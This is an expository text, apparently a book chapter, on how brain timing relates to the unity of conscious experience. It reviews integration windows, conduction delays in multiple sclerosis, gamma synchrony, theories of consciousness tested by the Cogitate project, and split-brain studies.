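The merging lines in Menétrey and colleagues' experiment showed that some windows are much longer than 80 milliseconds. Frank Scharnowski and colleagues (2009) found another long window by applying magnetic pulses to the visual cortex. They showed people two lines with opposite shifts in quick succession, which people saw as one. A pulse delivered up to about 400 milliseconds after the lines appeared could change which shift dominated. The brain had evidently kept some information about each line, even though people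 saw only one.

It isn't clear how much of this combining happens before anything becomes conscious. Menétrey and colleagues think the merging in their task is unconscious. But when Nathan Faivre and Christof Koch (2014) hid moving stimuli from awareness, people combined the movements only over short intervals of around 100 milliseconds, not over 400 or more. The tasks were different, so both findings could be right. They suggest that how long the brain can wait depends on what it is combining, and perhaps on whether the person is aware of it.

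Other experiments show that the brain doesn't always correct for delays. Konstantinos Moutoussis and Semir Zeki (1997) showed people squares that moved up and down while switching between red and green, and asked them which colour went with which direction. For the changes to seem simultaneous, the direction had to change roughly 70 to 80 milliseconds before the colour. Moutoussis and Zeki inferred that we become aware of colour before motion.

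Shin'ya Nishida and Alan Johnston (2002) disputed this. They found that the mismatch appeared when the changes were rapid but not when they were slow, and that people's reaction times didn't show a corresponding delay for motion. They proposed that people pair the wrong moments of change when the sequence gets too fast to follow. If so, the 80 milliseconds reflects an error in pairing rather than the time motion takes to become conscious.

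### Hearing speech before seeing it

*Sight and sound out of synch* (Freeman, Ipser and colleagues, 2013) describes PH, a 67-year-old retired pilot who hears people speak before he sees their lips move. He first noticed this while watching television and blamed poor dubbing, but then it began to happen in conversation. He also hears his own voice before he feels his jaw move. Brain scans showed two small areas of damage, one on a pathway involved in hearing.

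Freeman and colleagues showed PH short films of a person speaking, with the sound up to half a second early or late, and asked whether the voice or the lip movement came first. The voice had to come 210 milliseconds after the lip movement for the two to seem simultaneous to him. In the same trials, he reported which syllable he heard. This measured the McGurk illusion, in which the brain combines the voice with the lip movement, so that a voice saying "ba" over lips forming "ga", for example, sounds like "da". The illusion was strongest for PH when the voice came 240 milliseconds before the lip movement. So when the two were in sync, he judged the voice to be early, but his brain combined it with the lip movement as if it were late.

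PH is less unusual than he seems. His judgements of order were not abnormal compared with those of ten people of about his age, although his timing for the illusion was. Ten of 37 healthy people also reliably judged a voice and lip movement to be out of sync when they were simultaneous. Across all 37, errors in judging order and in timing for the illusion tended to go in opposite directions (the correlation was −0.47).

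To explain this, Freeman and colleagues suggest that the brain has many clocks and compares each one with their average. Suppose a brain has only two mechanisms. Sound arrives 400 milliseconds late in the damaged one, which combines speech with lip movements, and on time in the healthy one, which judges order. The average delay is 200 milliseconds, so relative to that average, sound is 200 milliseconds late in the damaged mechanism and 200 milliseconds early in the healthy one. This is close to what PH reports. The theory may apply only in some conditions, because a follow-up study, *Sight and sound persistently out of synch*, didn't find the opposing pattern when the two tasks used very different stimuli.

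Freeman and colleagues describe their results as showing "disunity", by which they mean that the brain has no single time for an event. They don't claim that PH's hearing and vision belong to separate experiences, and his complaint is some evidence that they belong to the same one. He notices that he hears a voice before he sees the lips move, which seems to require him to experience one followed by the other. If his hearing and vision were in separate streams, neither would contain the mismatch. A sceptic could reply that he works out the order by comparing two separate experiences, but PH describes the mismatch as something he perceives.

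### When something is represented, and when it seems to happen

Zeki drew a stronger conclusion than Freeman and colleagues. In *The Disunity of Consciousness* (2003), he argued that if we become aware of colour before motion, we have a separate "microconsciousness" for each, arising in different places at different times. On this view, when we see a red square move upwards, we first have separate experiences of red and of upward motion, which the brain then joins.

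Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne had already objected to this kind of inference in *Time and the Observer* (1992). They distinguish when the brain represents an event from when it represents the event as happening. A letter about Monday's events may arrive after a letter about Tuesday's, but the reader can still order the events by the dates in the letters. Similarly, the brain can register a colour 80 milliseconds before a movement and still represent them as simultaneous.

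One of their main examples is an experiment by Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau. A coloured spot appears for 150 milliseconds, and after a 50-millisecond gap, a spot of a different colour appears nearby for 150 milliseconds. People see one spot that moves and abruptly changes colour on the way. If the first spot is red and the second is green, people seem to see green before the green spot has appeared. The brain can't detect the second colour before it appears, so it must produce the change afterwards and represent it as having happened earlier.

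This could work in two obvious ways. The brain might hold back the whole experience until it has processed the second spot. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this "Stalinesque", after Stalin's show trials, because the brain stages a false event. Or the person might briefly experience two still spots before the brain replaces that memory with a false one. They call this "Orwellian", after the rewriting of history in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The person would say the same thing in either case, and Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that nothing in the brain would distinguish the two cases. They conclude that there is no fact about which account is right, because there is no particular point in the brain where a signal becomes conscious.

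Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne compare the brain to the British Empire at the end of the War of 1812. Diplomats signed a peace treaty in Ghent on 24 December 1814, but the armies at New Orleans fought a battle on 8 January because the news had not reached them. Officials in different places learned of the treaty on different days, so it would be a mistake to ask exactly which day the Empire learned of it. Likewise, the parts of a brain receive information at different moments, and there may be no exact millisecond at which the person becomes aware of it.

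The inference from delayed processing to divided experience assumes that each part of the brain produces its own experience when it finishes its work, so parts that finish at different times produce experiences at different times. If there is no point at which a part's finished work becomes an experience, a delay of 80 milliseconds between two processes doesn't show that there are two experiences 80 milliseconds apart.

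However, the distinction doesn't explain what makes an experience unified. Two people in different cities can both represent a lightning strike as happening at noon without sharing an experience. The parts of a brain presumably have to use each other's information as well as agree about when things happened. This puts a practical limit on delay even for Dennett and Kinsbourne, who accept that information has to arrive in time to guide what a person does.

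### Must experience match its own timing?

Some philosophers think the letter analogy fails because experience isn't a report about events. In *The Temporal Structure of Experience* (2014), Ian Phillips defends the view that an experience has the temporal structure it seems to have. On this view, someone who hears three notes in a row experiences the first, then the second, then the third. It would be odd if experience seemed to unfold in one order but really unfolded in another.

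A supporter of matching can respond to the apparent counterexample of the moving spot in two ways. One is to accept a short delay before any experience begins, as in the Stalinesque account, so that the brain has information about both spots before the person sees either. The other, which Phillips favours, is to treat a short stretch of experience as more basic than the instants within it. What someone experiences at an instant can then depend partly on what comes next, much as whether someone is halfway through a walk depends on how far they go on to walk.

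Geoffrey Lee (2014) bases an objection on how brains detect order. A brain can recognize that one note followed another only if a trace of the earlier note remains when the later one arrives, so that both can affect the same process. He argues that once the brain has the two traces together, the experience of the notes' order doesn't itself have to be spread out in that order. A defender of matching can accept this account of the mechanism but deny that it shows when the experience happens.

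Even if the timing we experience matches the timing of the experiences themselves, short delays needn't divide experience. Dainton thinks that experiences at slightly different times can be had together, and that this is how someone can hear one note give way to the next. On this view, a delay would be a problem only if it were longer than the relation of being experienced together can span. If an experience of red began 80 milliseconds before an experience of motion, the two could still be had together, provided that the relation can span 80 milliseconds.

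If unity requires co-instantiation, the brain's states must overlap in time instead. Suppose the brain's response to the colour lasts 200 milliseconds, and its response to the motion begins 80 milliseconds after the colour response starts. Both are then present for 120 milliseconds. This works only if the earlier state lasts until the later one begins, so Bennett's limit on the length of the window applies again.

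### Diseases that slow the signals

The most direct test of these views would slow the signals between regions of a living brain without slowing the regions themselves. Multiple sclerosis comes close to this because the immune system attacks myelin. Sorrentino and colleagues found longer delays across the whole brain in 18 patients than in their healthy volunteers. The increase was largest along the damaged connections, but signals between regions with no visible damage were also slower.

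The disease often affects the optic nerve (optic neuritis) and can delay the signals from one eye. Bruchmann, Korsukewitz and colleagues (2016), in *Dichoptic Metacontrast Masking Functions to Infer Transmission Delay in Optic Neuritis*, measured this delay by showing a grey disc to one eye and a surrounding ring to the other. At the right interval, the ring makes the disc hard to see. When the disc is shown to the slower eye, it must appear earlier for the ring to hide it, so swapping the eyes reveals the delay. The method gave usable results for six of the nine patients, and the difference averaged 28 milliseconds. An earlier study, which asked patients when flashes to each eye seemed simultaneous, had found delays of up to 110 milliseconds.

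When the signal from one eye is delayed, a moving object can appear closer or farther away than it is, which is known as the Pulfrich effect. The delayed signal shows the object where it was a moment ago, so the two eyes' signals place it in different positions, and the brain interprets the difference as depth. Suppose a ball crosses in front of someone at 20 centimetres per second, two metres away. With a delay of 28 milliseconds, the signals place it about 6 millimetres apart. If the person's eyes are 6.5 centimetres apart, the ball will appear roughly 16 centimetres too close or 19 centimetres too far, depending on which way it is moving. The person still sees one ball, so a delay of this size evidently doesn't stop the brain from combining the two signals, though it changes where the ball appears.

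*Cortical and white matter mapping in the visual system* reports that these patients usually recover sharpness, colour and contrast within weeks or months of an attack, but their motion perception can still be poor a year later. The underlying study, described in *The Afferent Visual Pathway*, followed 21 patients. This fits the idea that seeing motion depends more on timing than seeing a stationary letter does. The delays sometimes shrink as myelin grows back, and *Simulating the Effects of Partial Neural Conduction Delays* reports that in some patients they return to normal within two or three years.

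Damage deeper in the brain can affect whether a person sees something at all. Reuter, Del Cul and colleagues (2007), in *Intact subliminal processing and delayed conscious access in multiple sclerosis*, tested 22 patients with early multiple sclerosis and 22 healthy people. A digit appeared for 16 milliseconds, followed by surrounding symbols that could make it invisible. Patients needed a longer gap between the digit and the symbols than healthy people did to see the digit. But a digit they hadn't seen still sped up their response when it appeared again, just as it did for healthy people, so their early, unconscious processing seemed to be intact.

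*Delayed access to conscious processing in multiple sclerosis* (Has Silemek, Ranjeva and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result from 30 patients and 34 healthy people. The gap at which people's answers improved fastest was 50 milliseconds for the patients and 16 for the healthy people. Among patients, it was longer in those who had had the disease longer and in those with signs of damage to the corpus callosum, but it had no clear relationship to delays in the optic nerve.

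These figures show how far ahead of the symbols a digit must appear to avoid being hidden by them. They don't mean that patients see things 34 milliseconds late. Delay could explain the difference if seeing the digit requires distant brain regions to send signals back and forth, because a slower exchange would give the symbols more time to interrupt. But damaged fibres also lose signals, which might have the same effect. Bruchmann and colleagues point out that a general delay in signals from the eyes would affect the digit and the symbols equally, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

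These experiments measured whether people saw a digit or disc, or how quickly activity spread, but none tested whether slower signals divide a patient's experience. A patient who misses the digit experiences one fewer thing, but may still experience everything else together. Patients' everyday complaints wouldn't settle the question either, because someone whose experience had divided might not experience the gap. Researchers could test this better by presenting two things at once, such as a sound and a touch, to patients with different measured delays, and asking whether they noticed each one and whether they experienced the two together.

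Healthy children also have slow signals, but without any damage. Van Blooijs and colleagues found that responses along the longest bundles took around 45 to 55 milliseconds in childhood, about twice as long as in adults, and kept getting faster until at least age 30. Nobody takes this to mean that a seven-year-old's mind is less unified. But Andrea Hillock, Albert Powers and Mark Wallace found in 2011 that children also combine sights and sounds across longer gaps in time than adults do. If children's integration windows are longer in general, their delay ratio could be close to an adult's even though their signals take twice as long.

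## Must distant brain areas act in step for an experience to be one?

Signals that leave together in a brain often arrive at different times, so arrival times alone don't show which signals concern the same thing. The neurons that respond to a ball's colour and those that respond to its movement are also mostly in different parts of the cortex. In the late 1980s, work by Charles Gray and Wolf Singer suggested that the brain might link these neurons by having those that respond to the same object fire in step.

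### Synchrony as a label

The psychologist Peter Milner had suggested something similar in 1974. *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination* (2026) quotes his conjecture that cells excited by neighbouring parts of a figure might synchronize, which would link the parts and keep the signals from different objects separate. Gray and Singer recorded from the visual cortex of cats and found neurons firing together 30 to 60 times a second in response to coherent stimuli. In one version of the experiment, two groups of neurons synchronized when a single long bar swept across their patches of the visual field, but not when two short bars crossed the patches in opposite directions.

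These rhythms belong to the gamma band, roughly 30 to 100 cycles per second (Hz). Francis Crick and Christof Koch went further and proposed that synchrony at around 40 Hz is a mark of conscious perception. *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness* describes some early evidence for this, including an experiment in which researchers showed a different image to each of a cat's eyes. Gamma synchrony followed whichever image the cat perceived.

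However, labelling the features of an object is different from unifying an experience. Suppose someone sees a red ball on a green lawn. If synchrony labels the features that belong together, the neurons for "red" and "round" fire in step with each other but out of step with those for "green" and "flat". The person still sees the ball and the lawn together, so the synchrony that joins red to round can't also unify the whole experience.

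A defender could propose a broader kind of synchrony that covers everything the person experiences. *Rhythms of Consciousness* does this, proposing that a person is conscious of whatever one large group of gamma-synchronous neurons represents at the time. The group forms and dissolves a few times a second, which would allow one new experience per cycle. As evidence, the paper cites the finding that people often miss a second stimulus that follows the first by 180 to 500 milliseconds, most often at about 225. But people may miss it because of a limit on attention or memory, as in Sperling's letter experiment, rather than a limit on experience. And if the same synchronous group represents both the ball and the lawn, something other than synchrony has to keep their features apart.

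### When a slower signal works better

Synchrony might instead matter because it helps signals get through. Pascal Fries proposes in *Rhythms for Cognition* (2015) that synchrony controls how well groups of neurons communicate. In each cycle of a gamma rhythm, a group becomes easy to excite, and then inhibition shuts it down. A signal that arrives before the inhibition can make the group fire, but the same signal has much less effect if it arrives a little later.

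At 40 Hz a cycle lasts 25 milliseconds. If f is the frequency and τ the conduction delay, a signal spends this many cycles on the way:

f × τ

Suppose the sender transmits at its peak, and the receiver responds best at its own peak and worst half a cycle later. The table shows what happens when both areas peak at the same moment, or when the receiver peaks half a cycle after the sender.

| Conduction delay | Cycles on the way | Both peak together | Receiver peaks half a cycle later |
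| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 ms | 0.1 | Arrives near the best moment | Arrives near the worst moment |
| 12.5 ms | 0.5 | Arrives at the worst moment | Arrives at the best moment |
| 25 ms | 1 | Arrives at the best moment | Arrives at the worst moment |
| 37.5 ms | 1.5 | Arrives at the worst moment | Arrives at the best moment |

A signal's effectiveness depends on how well its delay matches the rhythm of the two areas. If both areas peak together, slowing the signal from 12.5 to 25 milliseconds makes it more effective. If the delay is 12.5 milliseconds, the areas communicate best when their peaks alternate.

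Recurrent exchange is more demanding, because signals have to arrive at a good moment in both directions. With equal delays each way, this happens only if the round trip lasts a whole number of cycles. If each delay is 20 milliseconds, the round trip lasts 1.6 cycles at 40 Hz, but one cycle at 25 Hz and two at 50 Hz. Two areas might therefore be able to compensate for a delay by changing the frequency of their rhythm. In a computer model of two groups of neurons, *Phase-Coherence Transitions and Communication in the Gamma Range between Delay-Coupled Neuronal Populations* likewise found that the delay between the groups affected the frequencies at which they peaked together and those at which they alternated.

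By this arithmetic, a delay of 250 milliseconds would also work at 40 Hz, since it lasts exactly ten cycles. But if the rhythm drifted to 42 Hz, the delay would last 10.5 cycles, and the signal would arrive half a cycle out of step, which is the worst timing. The same drift would lengthen a 25-millisecond delay only from 1 cycle to 1.05. Real gamma rhythms come in short, irregular bursts, so long delays are hard to match to the rhythm even when the average frequency is right.

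Both fast and slow fibres connect the same two regions, which also makes it harder for the regions to act in step. Impulses that arrive 40 milliseconds apart are 1.6 cycles apart at 40 Hz, a gamma frequency, but only a fifth of a cycle apart at 5 Hz. Slow rhythms can therefore tolerate longer and more varied delays than gamma rhythms can.

### How areas stay in step across a delay

Two brain areas can stay in step without exchanging a message before every cycle, like clocks synchronized over a slow link. A third area might drive them both. The pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain, sends a rhythm of about 10 Hz to several visual areas. Greenwood and Ward (2024), in *Attentional selection and communication through coherence*, describe how this slow rhythm could organize the faster gamma rhythms in two areas and help them communicate.

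Areas can also adjust to each other over several cycles. Suppose one rhythm runs slightly faster than another and pulls on it. In a simple model that ignores the delay, the difference between their phases, φ, changes at the rate

dφ/dt = Δω − K · sin φ

Here Δω is the difference between the two rhythms' natural frequencies in radians per second, and K is the strength of the coupling. The rhythms lock together if K is at least Δω. For rhythms of 40 and 41 Hz, Δω is about 6.3, so a coupling of 12.6 per second is enough to lock them. The slower one then lags by about a twelfth of a cycle, or roughly 2 milliseconds.

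Karimian, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of gamma synchrony predict figure–ground perception in texture stimuli*, use this principle to defend the idea that synchrony groups the parts of a figure. Critics have objected that gamma frequency varies with the stimulus and that synchrony weakens with distance, so the parts of a single object might fail to synchronize. Karimian and colleagues reply that these properties help with grouping, because similar, nearby patches synchronize and very different or distant ones don't, which is often how a scene divides into objects.

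To test this, they showed eight people textures in which the patches of a hidden rectangle had more similar contrasts than the background. The participants had to say whether the rectangle was upright or on its side. They did worse when the contrasts within the rectangle varied more and when the patches were farther apart, as the coupling model predicts. An increase of one standard deviation in the model's synchrony roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. This is good support for a link between synchrony and grouping, but the researchers simulated the synchrony rather than recording it from the participants' brains. The experiment also tested how people group patches into a figure, which doesn't explain why they experience the figure and the background together.

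The neuroscientist Walter Freeman argued that distant brain areas fall into step too quickly for nerve signals alone to explain, and that electric fields must help. His argument is strongest for areas that have just begun to synchronize, because areas already in a steady rhythm can stay synchronized despite long signal delays.

### Seen and unseen words

*Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception* (Melloni, Molina and colleagues, 2007) tested whether synchrony between distant brain areas accompanies awareness. The researchers showed fifteen people a word for 33 milliseconds between two patterns, then asked them whether a second word was the same. By changing the brightness of the patterns, they made the first word visible or invisible. People were right 94.5% of the time when they could see it and 52.2%, about chance, when they couldn't.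 In a separate experiment, an unseen word with a related meaning sped up responses to the next word by 15 milliseconds, which showed that the brain still processed the invisible words.

Electrodes on the scalp picked up similar amounts of gamma activity for seen and unseen words. The difference was in how activity in distant places lined up, which the researchers measured with a phase-locking value:

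PLV = | (1/N) Σ e<sup>iφₙ</sup> |

Here φₙ is the phase difference between two electrodes on trial n, and N is the number of trials. The value is 1 if the difference is the same on every trial and close to 0 if it varies at random. Two areas that always peak a quarter of a cycle apart therefore count as perfectly synchronous. From 80 to 130 milliseconds after the word appeared, synchrony at 50 to 57 Hz was higher for seen words. The phase differences weren't centred on zero, which suggests the electrodes weren't just picking up the same source.

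This was a small study, and the main difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044) and lasted less than three cycles of the rhythm. But *Dynamic large-scale network synchronization from perception to action* reports a compatible result for weak touches. Synchrony between areas was stronger when people noticed the touch, and gamma synchrony fell below its usual level when they missed it.

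Melloni and colleagues leave open whether the synchrony is itself awareness or only triggers the processes that produce it. Someone who misses the word, like someone who misses the hidden digits in the multiple sclerosis studies, may still have a single experience of everything else. At most, synchrony here helps determine what becomes part of that experience.

### Pulses that stop spreading

Deep sleep offers a different test, because consciousness fades while neurons remain active. Massimini, Ferrarelli and colleagues (2005), in *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep*, applied magnetic pulses to an area involved in planning movement and recorded the response across the scalp. When people were awake, the stimulated area responded after about 15 milliseconds, and activity then spread to connected areas several centimetres away. In deep sleep the first response was stronger,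 but it soon died out and didn't spread.

Tononi and Massimini (2008), in *Why Does Consciousness Fade in Early Sleep?*, report that the waking response lasted about 300 milliseconds. In deep sleep it was over by 150 milliseconds, and its first wave was twice as large as in waking. So the signals didn't merely take longer to reach distant areas. Tononi and Massimini suspect that sleeping neurons fall silent soon after a burst of activity, which stops them from passing it on.

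A response that spreads across the brain is not enough for consciousness either. Stronger pulses to a well-connected area near the top of the brain produced a response across much of the sleeping cortex, but it was the same slow wave each time, spreading "like an oil spot". Tononi and Massimini conclude that consciousness requires brain areas to affect one another in varied ways, as integrated information theory implies.

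They also cite evidence that synchrony can continue without consciousness. Some studies found that gamma synchrony barely changes between waking and sleep, and that synchrony in slower rhythms increases in deep sleep. This is a problem for the view that synchrony is enough to produce experience, but less so for the view that synchrony unifies experiences that something else produces, because a dreamless sleeper may have no experiences to unify.

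In HealthDay's *Brain Shifts During Sleep*, the sleep researcher Robert Stickgold agreed that the pulses revealed a breakdown in communication but doubted that the study had tied this breakdown to consciousness. Sleep changes many things at once. Later studies strengthened the case for a link by finding a similarly simple response under several anaesthetics, and a more complex one in people who were unresponsive but reported dreams when they woke. None of these studies shows what happens to the unity of experience as communication fails. A sleeping brain might have no experience, or many small, local experiences that nobody can report.

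### What the main theories require of timing

Several leading theories require brain areas to influence one another, but at different times and for different lengths of time.

| Theory | What has to happen | Timescale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent processing theory | Later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones | After a first forward sweep of up to about 100 ms |
| Global workspace theory | Frontal and other areas suddenly amplify information and share it widely | 300 to 500 ms after something appears |
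| Integrated information theory | Areas at the back of the cortex keep affecting one another | For as long as the experience lasts, in steps of about 100 ms |

In Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, the visual system can identify a face using only signals that move forward through it, but the person consciously sees the face only if signals also return to earlier areas. The relevant delay is therefore the time for the round trip. Longer delays would postpone the experience, and might prevent it if activity in the earlier areas had changed before the returning signals arrived.

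Global workspace theory compares consciousness to information that becomes available to the whole brain at once. The sudden amplification of this information, which the theory's supporters call ignition, depends on loops of activity between distant areas. A moderate delay might only make ignition late, but a longer one could stop the loops from sustaining themselves. Melloni and colleagues suggest that the early synchrony they found triggers ignition, and they note that the synchrony was briefer than expected under either this theory or Lamme's.

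In integrated information theory, the relevant timescale is the one on which a system is most integrated. To find it, one would describe the system in time steps of different lengths, such as 1, 10 or 100 milliseconds, calculate Φ, the theory's measure of integration, for each, and choose the length that gives the highest value.

A simple example shows why neither very short nor very long steps would give the highest Φ. Suppose two parts each copy the other's state, which is either 0 or 1, with a delay of 20 milliseconds and a 10% chance of error. Over a step of 1 millisecond, changing one part makes no difference to the other, because the signal hasn't arrived. Over 20 milliseconds, the state of one part gives 0.53 bits of information about the next state of the other. Over 100 milliseconds, the signal crosses five times and errors build up, so the figure drops to 0.08 bits. Calculating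 Φ is more complicated than this but involves a similar trade-off.

Slowing everything in this system equally would leave its integration unchanged, but slowing only the link between its two parts tenfold might not. Each part might have rich internal connections that work best over 20 milliseconds, while the two parts affect each other only over 200. If the separate parts had a higher Φ than the whole, there would be two subjects according to the theory. Delay could therefore divide a mind even if its parts stayed in step.

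### Testing two theories on 256 people

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a project called Cogitate. Supporters of the two theories agreed in advance on what would count against each, and neutral researchers then ran the experiment. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded blood flow in the brain in 120 people, magnetic fields in 102, and electrical activity from inside the brain in 34 people with epilepsy.

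Integrated information theory predicted that areas that respond to a particular category, such as faces, would stay synchronized with early visual areas for as long as the person saw the picture. The researchers instead found synchrony that lasted less than 0.75 seconds and occurred below 25 Hz, not in the gamma band. It was mostly a by-product of the picture's appearance, which sets off a response in each area after a fairly fixed delay, so the areas can look synchronized without exchanging signals.

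The theory did better on its prediction that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the picture was shown. Of 657 electrodes there, 25 showed this pattern. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of frontal activity when the picture appeared and another when it vanished, but none of the 655 frontal electrodes showed this pattern. A separate, unplanned analysis did find brief links between frontal and category-specific areas at about the time global workspace theory predicted. These links were in the strength of the activity, not in the timing of its peaks.

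The missing synchrony counts against integrated information theory, but not decisively. Only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas. In the recordings from inside the brain, the evidence against gamma synchrony ranged from almost none to moderate: the data were between 1.15 and 4.9 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The test also looked for synchrony that differed between categories, so it could have missed synchrony that was the same for faces and objects.

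Ferrante and colleagues note that theories based on synchrony don't share this prediction. Crick and Koch's idea could still be right if a short burst of synchrony were enough to start an experience and something else then maintained it. The result is harder to reconcile with the view that synchrony holds an experience together at every moment, since a person can look at a face for 1.5 seconds without it separating from the rest of what they see.

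*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the more important lesson of Cogitate concerns measurement, because different theories can make the same prediction about a brain area. More detailed recordings may help. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from individual neurons much more easily. The Cogitate team has also released its magnetic recordings, described in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* (2026), so other researchers could look for kinds of synchrony that the original test didn't cover.

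### Does synchrony unify, help or just come along?

The link between synchrony and awareness could have several explanations. The unity of experience might consist in synchrony. Synchrony might instead help brain areas exchange information, and that exchange might be what unifies experience. Or synchrony might be a side effect of the exchange.

Hunt and Schooler (2019), in *The Easy Part of the Hard Problem*, defend a version of the first view. They are panpsychists who think even simple things have some experience, and they propose that small minds combine into a larger one when they share a rhythm. One objection is that two strangers watching the same flickering light can have synchronized brain activity without sharing an experience. Hunt and Schooler could reply that the strangers' brains aren't coupled. They also say that a shared rhythm matters because it makes information flow faster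 and more richly. But if that is why synchrony unifies minds, the exchange of information seems to be what unifies them.

Synchrony matters for another reason if experience requires co-instantiation, because areas that are active in step are active at the same instant. But synchrony can make communication worse. Suppose two areas with a 12.5-millisecond delay between them each fire for 5 milliseconds in every 25. They exchange signals best when they alternate, but then they never fire at the same time. Whether this violates the condition in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* depends on whether the ingredients of experience are the bursts themselves or longer-lasting states of the neurons.

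*Enhanced behavioral performance through interareal gamma and beta synchronization* reports that performance is better when brain areas are more synchronized. This fits the view that synchrony helps areas communicate, but areas that communicate well might become synchronized as a result. According to Greenwood and Ward, definitive evidence that synchrony causes communication is still missing. They describe one experiment in which switching off part of the pulvinar showed that the pulvinar helps synchronize two areas of the cortex, but this doesn't show what effect the synchrony has.

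Synchrony could also be a side effect because of how electrodes work. An electrode in area B picks up B's own activity and also the currents that input from area A produces there. If A's rhythm has power P<sub>A</sub>, B's own activity has power P<sub>B</sub>, and the input has strength w, then a standard measure of synchrony between the two recordings, the squared coherence, is

w²P<sub>A</sub> / (w²P<sub>A</sub> + P<sub>B</sub>)

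If A's rhythm is ten times as powerful as B's activity and w is 0.3, the result is 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though B hasn't adjusted its rhythm. *Attentional modulation of inter-areal coherence explained by frequency shifts* applies this kind of model to changes in synchrony when an animal pays attention. The two explanations can both be partly right. Greenwood and Ward suggest that synchrony may help transmit information that someone attends to, and be a side effect elsewhere. *Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory of Normalization and Inter-areal Communication* (2025) proposes that the same mechanism produces both synchrony and effective communication.

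Researchers could test these views against each other by controlling the rhythms directly. Suppose they drove two areas at 40 Hz in someone who already had electrodes in their brain, and signals took 12.5 milliseconds, or half a cycle, to travel between the areas. If unity requires the areas to peak together, a colour represented in one and a movement represented in the other should be easiest to experience together when the peaks coincide. If synchrony matters because it helps signals get through, this should be easiest when the peaks alternate. If synchrony is only a side effect, shifting the peaks should make little difference. As a check, researchers could repeat the test with two areas 25 milliseconds apart, where coinciding peaks should work best on both of the first two views.

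That experiment wouldn't rule out the view that unity consists in any fixed time relation, including alternation. To test this, researchers would have to keep the areas exchanging signals while removing the synchrony. An implanted device could hold each signal for a few milliseconds and release it when the receiving area was ready, while the two rhythms drifted freely. If the person still experienced the colour and the movement together, synchrony would be one way of getting signals through, but not what makes the experience one. Magnetic pulses could confirm that activity was still spreading between the areas. The person's report would be harder to interpret, because they might work out that the colour and the movement occurred together without experiencing them together.

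## What do cut, narrow and shared connections show?

Nobody has yet delayed the signals between two areas of a living human brain without changing anything else, but surgeons have made a cruder change by cutting the connections. In a callosotomy, they cut the corpus callosum to stop epileptic seizures from spreading between the two halves of the brain. In an older operation, the commissurotomy, they also cut some smaller tracts. People who have had either operation are called split-brain patients.

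If unified experience requires a lot of fast signaling between the hemispheres, split-brain patients should have lost it, but their daily lives give little sign of this. Bayne (2008) points out in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* that they can drive and hold down jobs, and that early researchers were baffled to find no impairment at all.

### What patients can do with a divided brain

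Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga found the impairment in the 1960s by sending information to one hemisphere at a time. Whatever a person sees to the left of where they are looking goes to the right hemisphere, and vice versa. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand, and the left one usually controls speech.

Lövgren (2025), in *Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain*, describes the best-known experiment. The word "key" appears on the patient's left and "ring" on her right for 100 milliseconds, too short a time for her to move her eyes. She says she saw "ring" and denies seeing another word. But when she feels for the matching object with her left hand, she chooses a key and ignores both a ring and a keyring. When asked what she picked, she says a ring.

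The hemispheres keep some contact, because the surgery leaves the deeper parts of the brain connected. Bayne reports that most patients can still compare the size and movement of things on their left and right, though usually not their shape or colour. A distressing picture shown only to the right hemisphere also often seems to affect the mood patients express when they talk.

Information can also leave the brain and come back in. In *Self-Consciousness and 'Split' Brains*, Godfrey-Smith describes patients who used a finger of the left hand to write on the back of the right hand, apparently to pass on what the right hemisphere had seen. Experimenters sometimes had to tell them, "Don't write!" In 1982, Donald and Valerie MacKay flashed a digit on the left to a patient known as Joe. He guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he named the correct number.

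Joe's method was slow and carried little information. Picking out one of ten digits takes about 3.3 bits. If he needed three or four guesses at two seconds each, the link carried about half a bit per second, and each guess took as long as twenty 100-millisecond integration windows.

### Divided perception, undivided control?

In *Split brain*, Pinto and colleagues (2017) challenged the classic picture by extensively testing two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. As expected, the patients couldn't compare things shown on opposite sides. But they could tell when something had appeared anywhere in view, and they recognized what it was, where it was and how it was oriented well above chance. Answering with the left hand, the right hand or aloud made no difference, even on trials where they felt confident. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery divides perception but doesn't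 create two perceivers.

These results have other possible explanations. Each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side, and deep connections might carry enough information for an answer. The patients might also have cued themselves with tiny movements of the eyes or face. Michael Miller's group has since given some newer patients in Germany a computerized version of the task while tracking their eyes. According to his abstract in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), they found no sign of a single control system. The abstract gives no scores for this task, so it is hard to judge how strongly this finding counts against the earlier result.

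Even unified control wouldn't settle whether experience is unified. Schechter and Bayne (2021), in *Consciousness after split-brain surgery*, distinguish being a single agent from having a single experience. Two pilots can fly a plane smoothly together without sharing their visual experiences. Schechter and Bayne think the results are hard to reconcile with fully unified experience, because the patient who could respond to stimuli on either side still couldn't compare stimuli across the two sides.

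### One subject or two?

Bayne and Chalmers once suggested that split-brain patients might experience both words together but be unable to report them together, as in Sperling's letter experiment. By 2008, Bayne had found problems with this idea. People in Sperling's experiment said they had seen more letters than they could report, but split-brain patients don't say this about the words. A limit on reporting also doesn't explain why the left hand can pick out a key but not a ring, since a ring is no harder to pick out.

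Lövgren argues that if the patient is a single subject, she experiences the two words separately. To find the key, she has to understand the word, work out what a key would feel like and recognize it by touch, which suggests she saw the word consciously. If she is conscious of both words but can't use them together for anything, the simplest explanation is that she doesn't experience them together.

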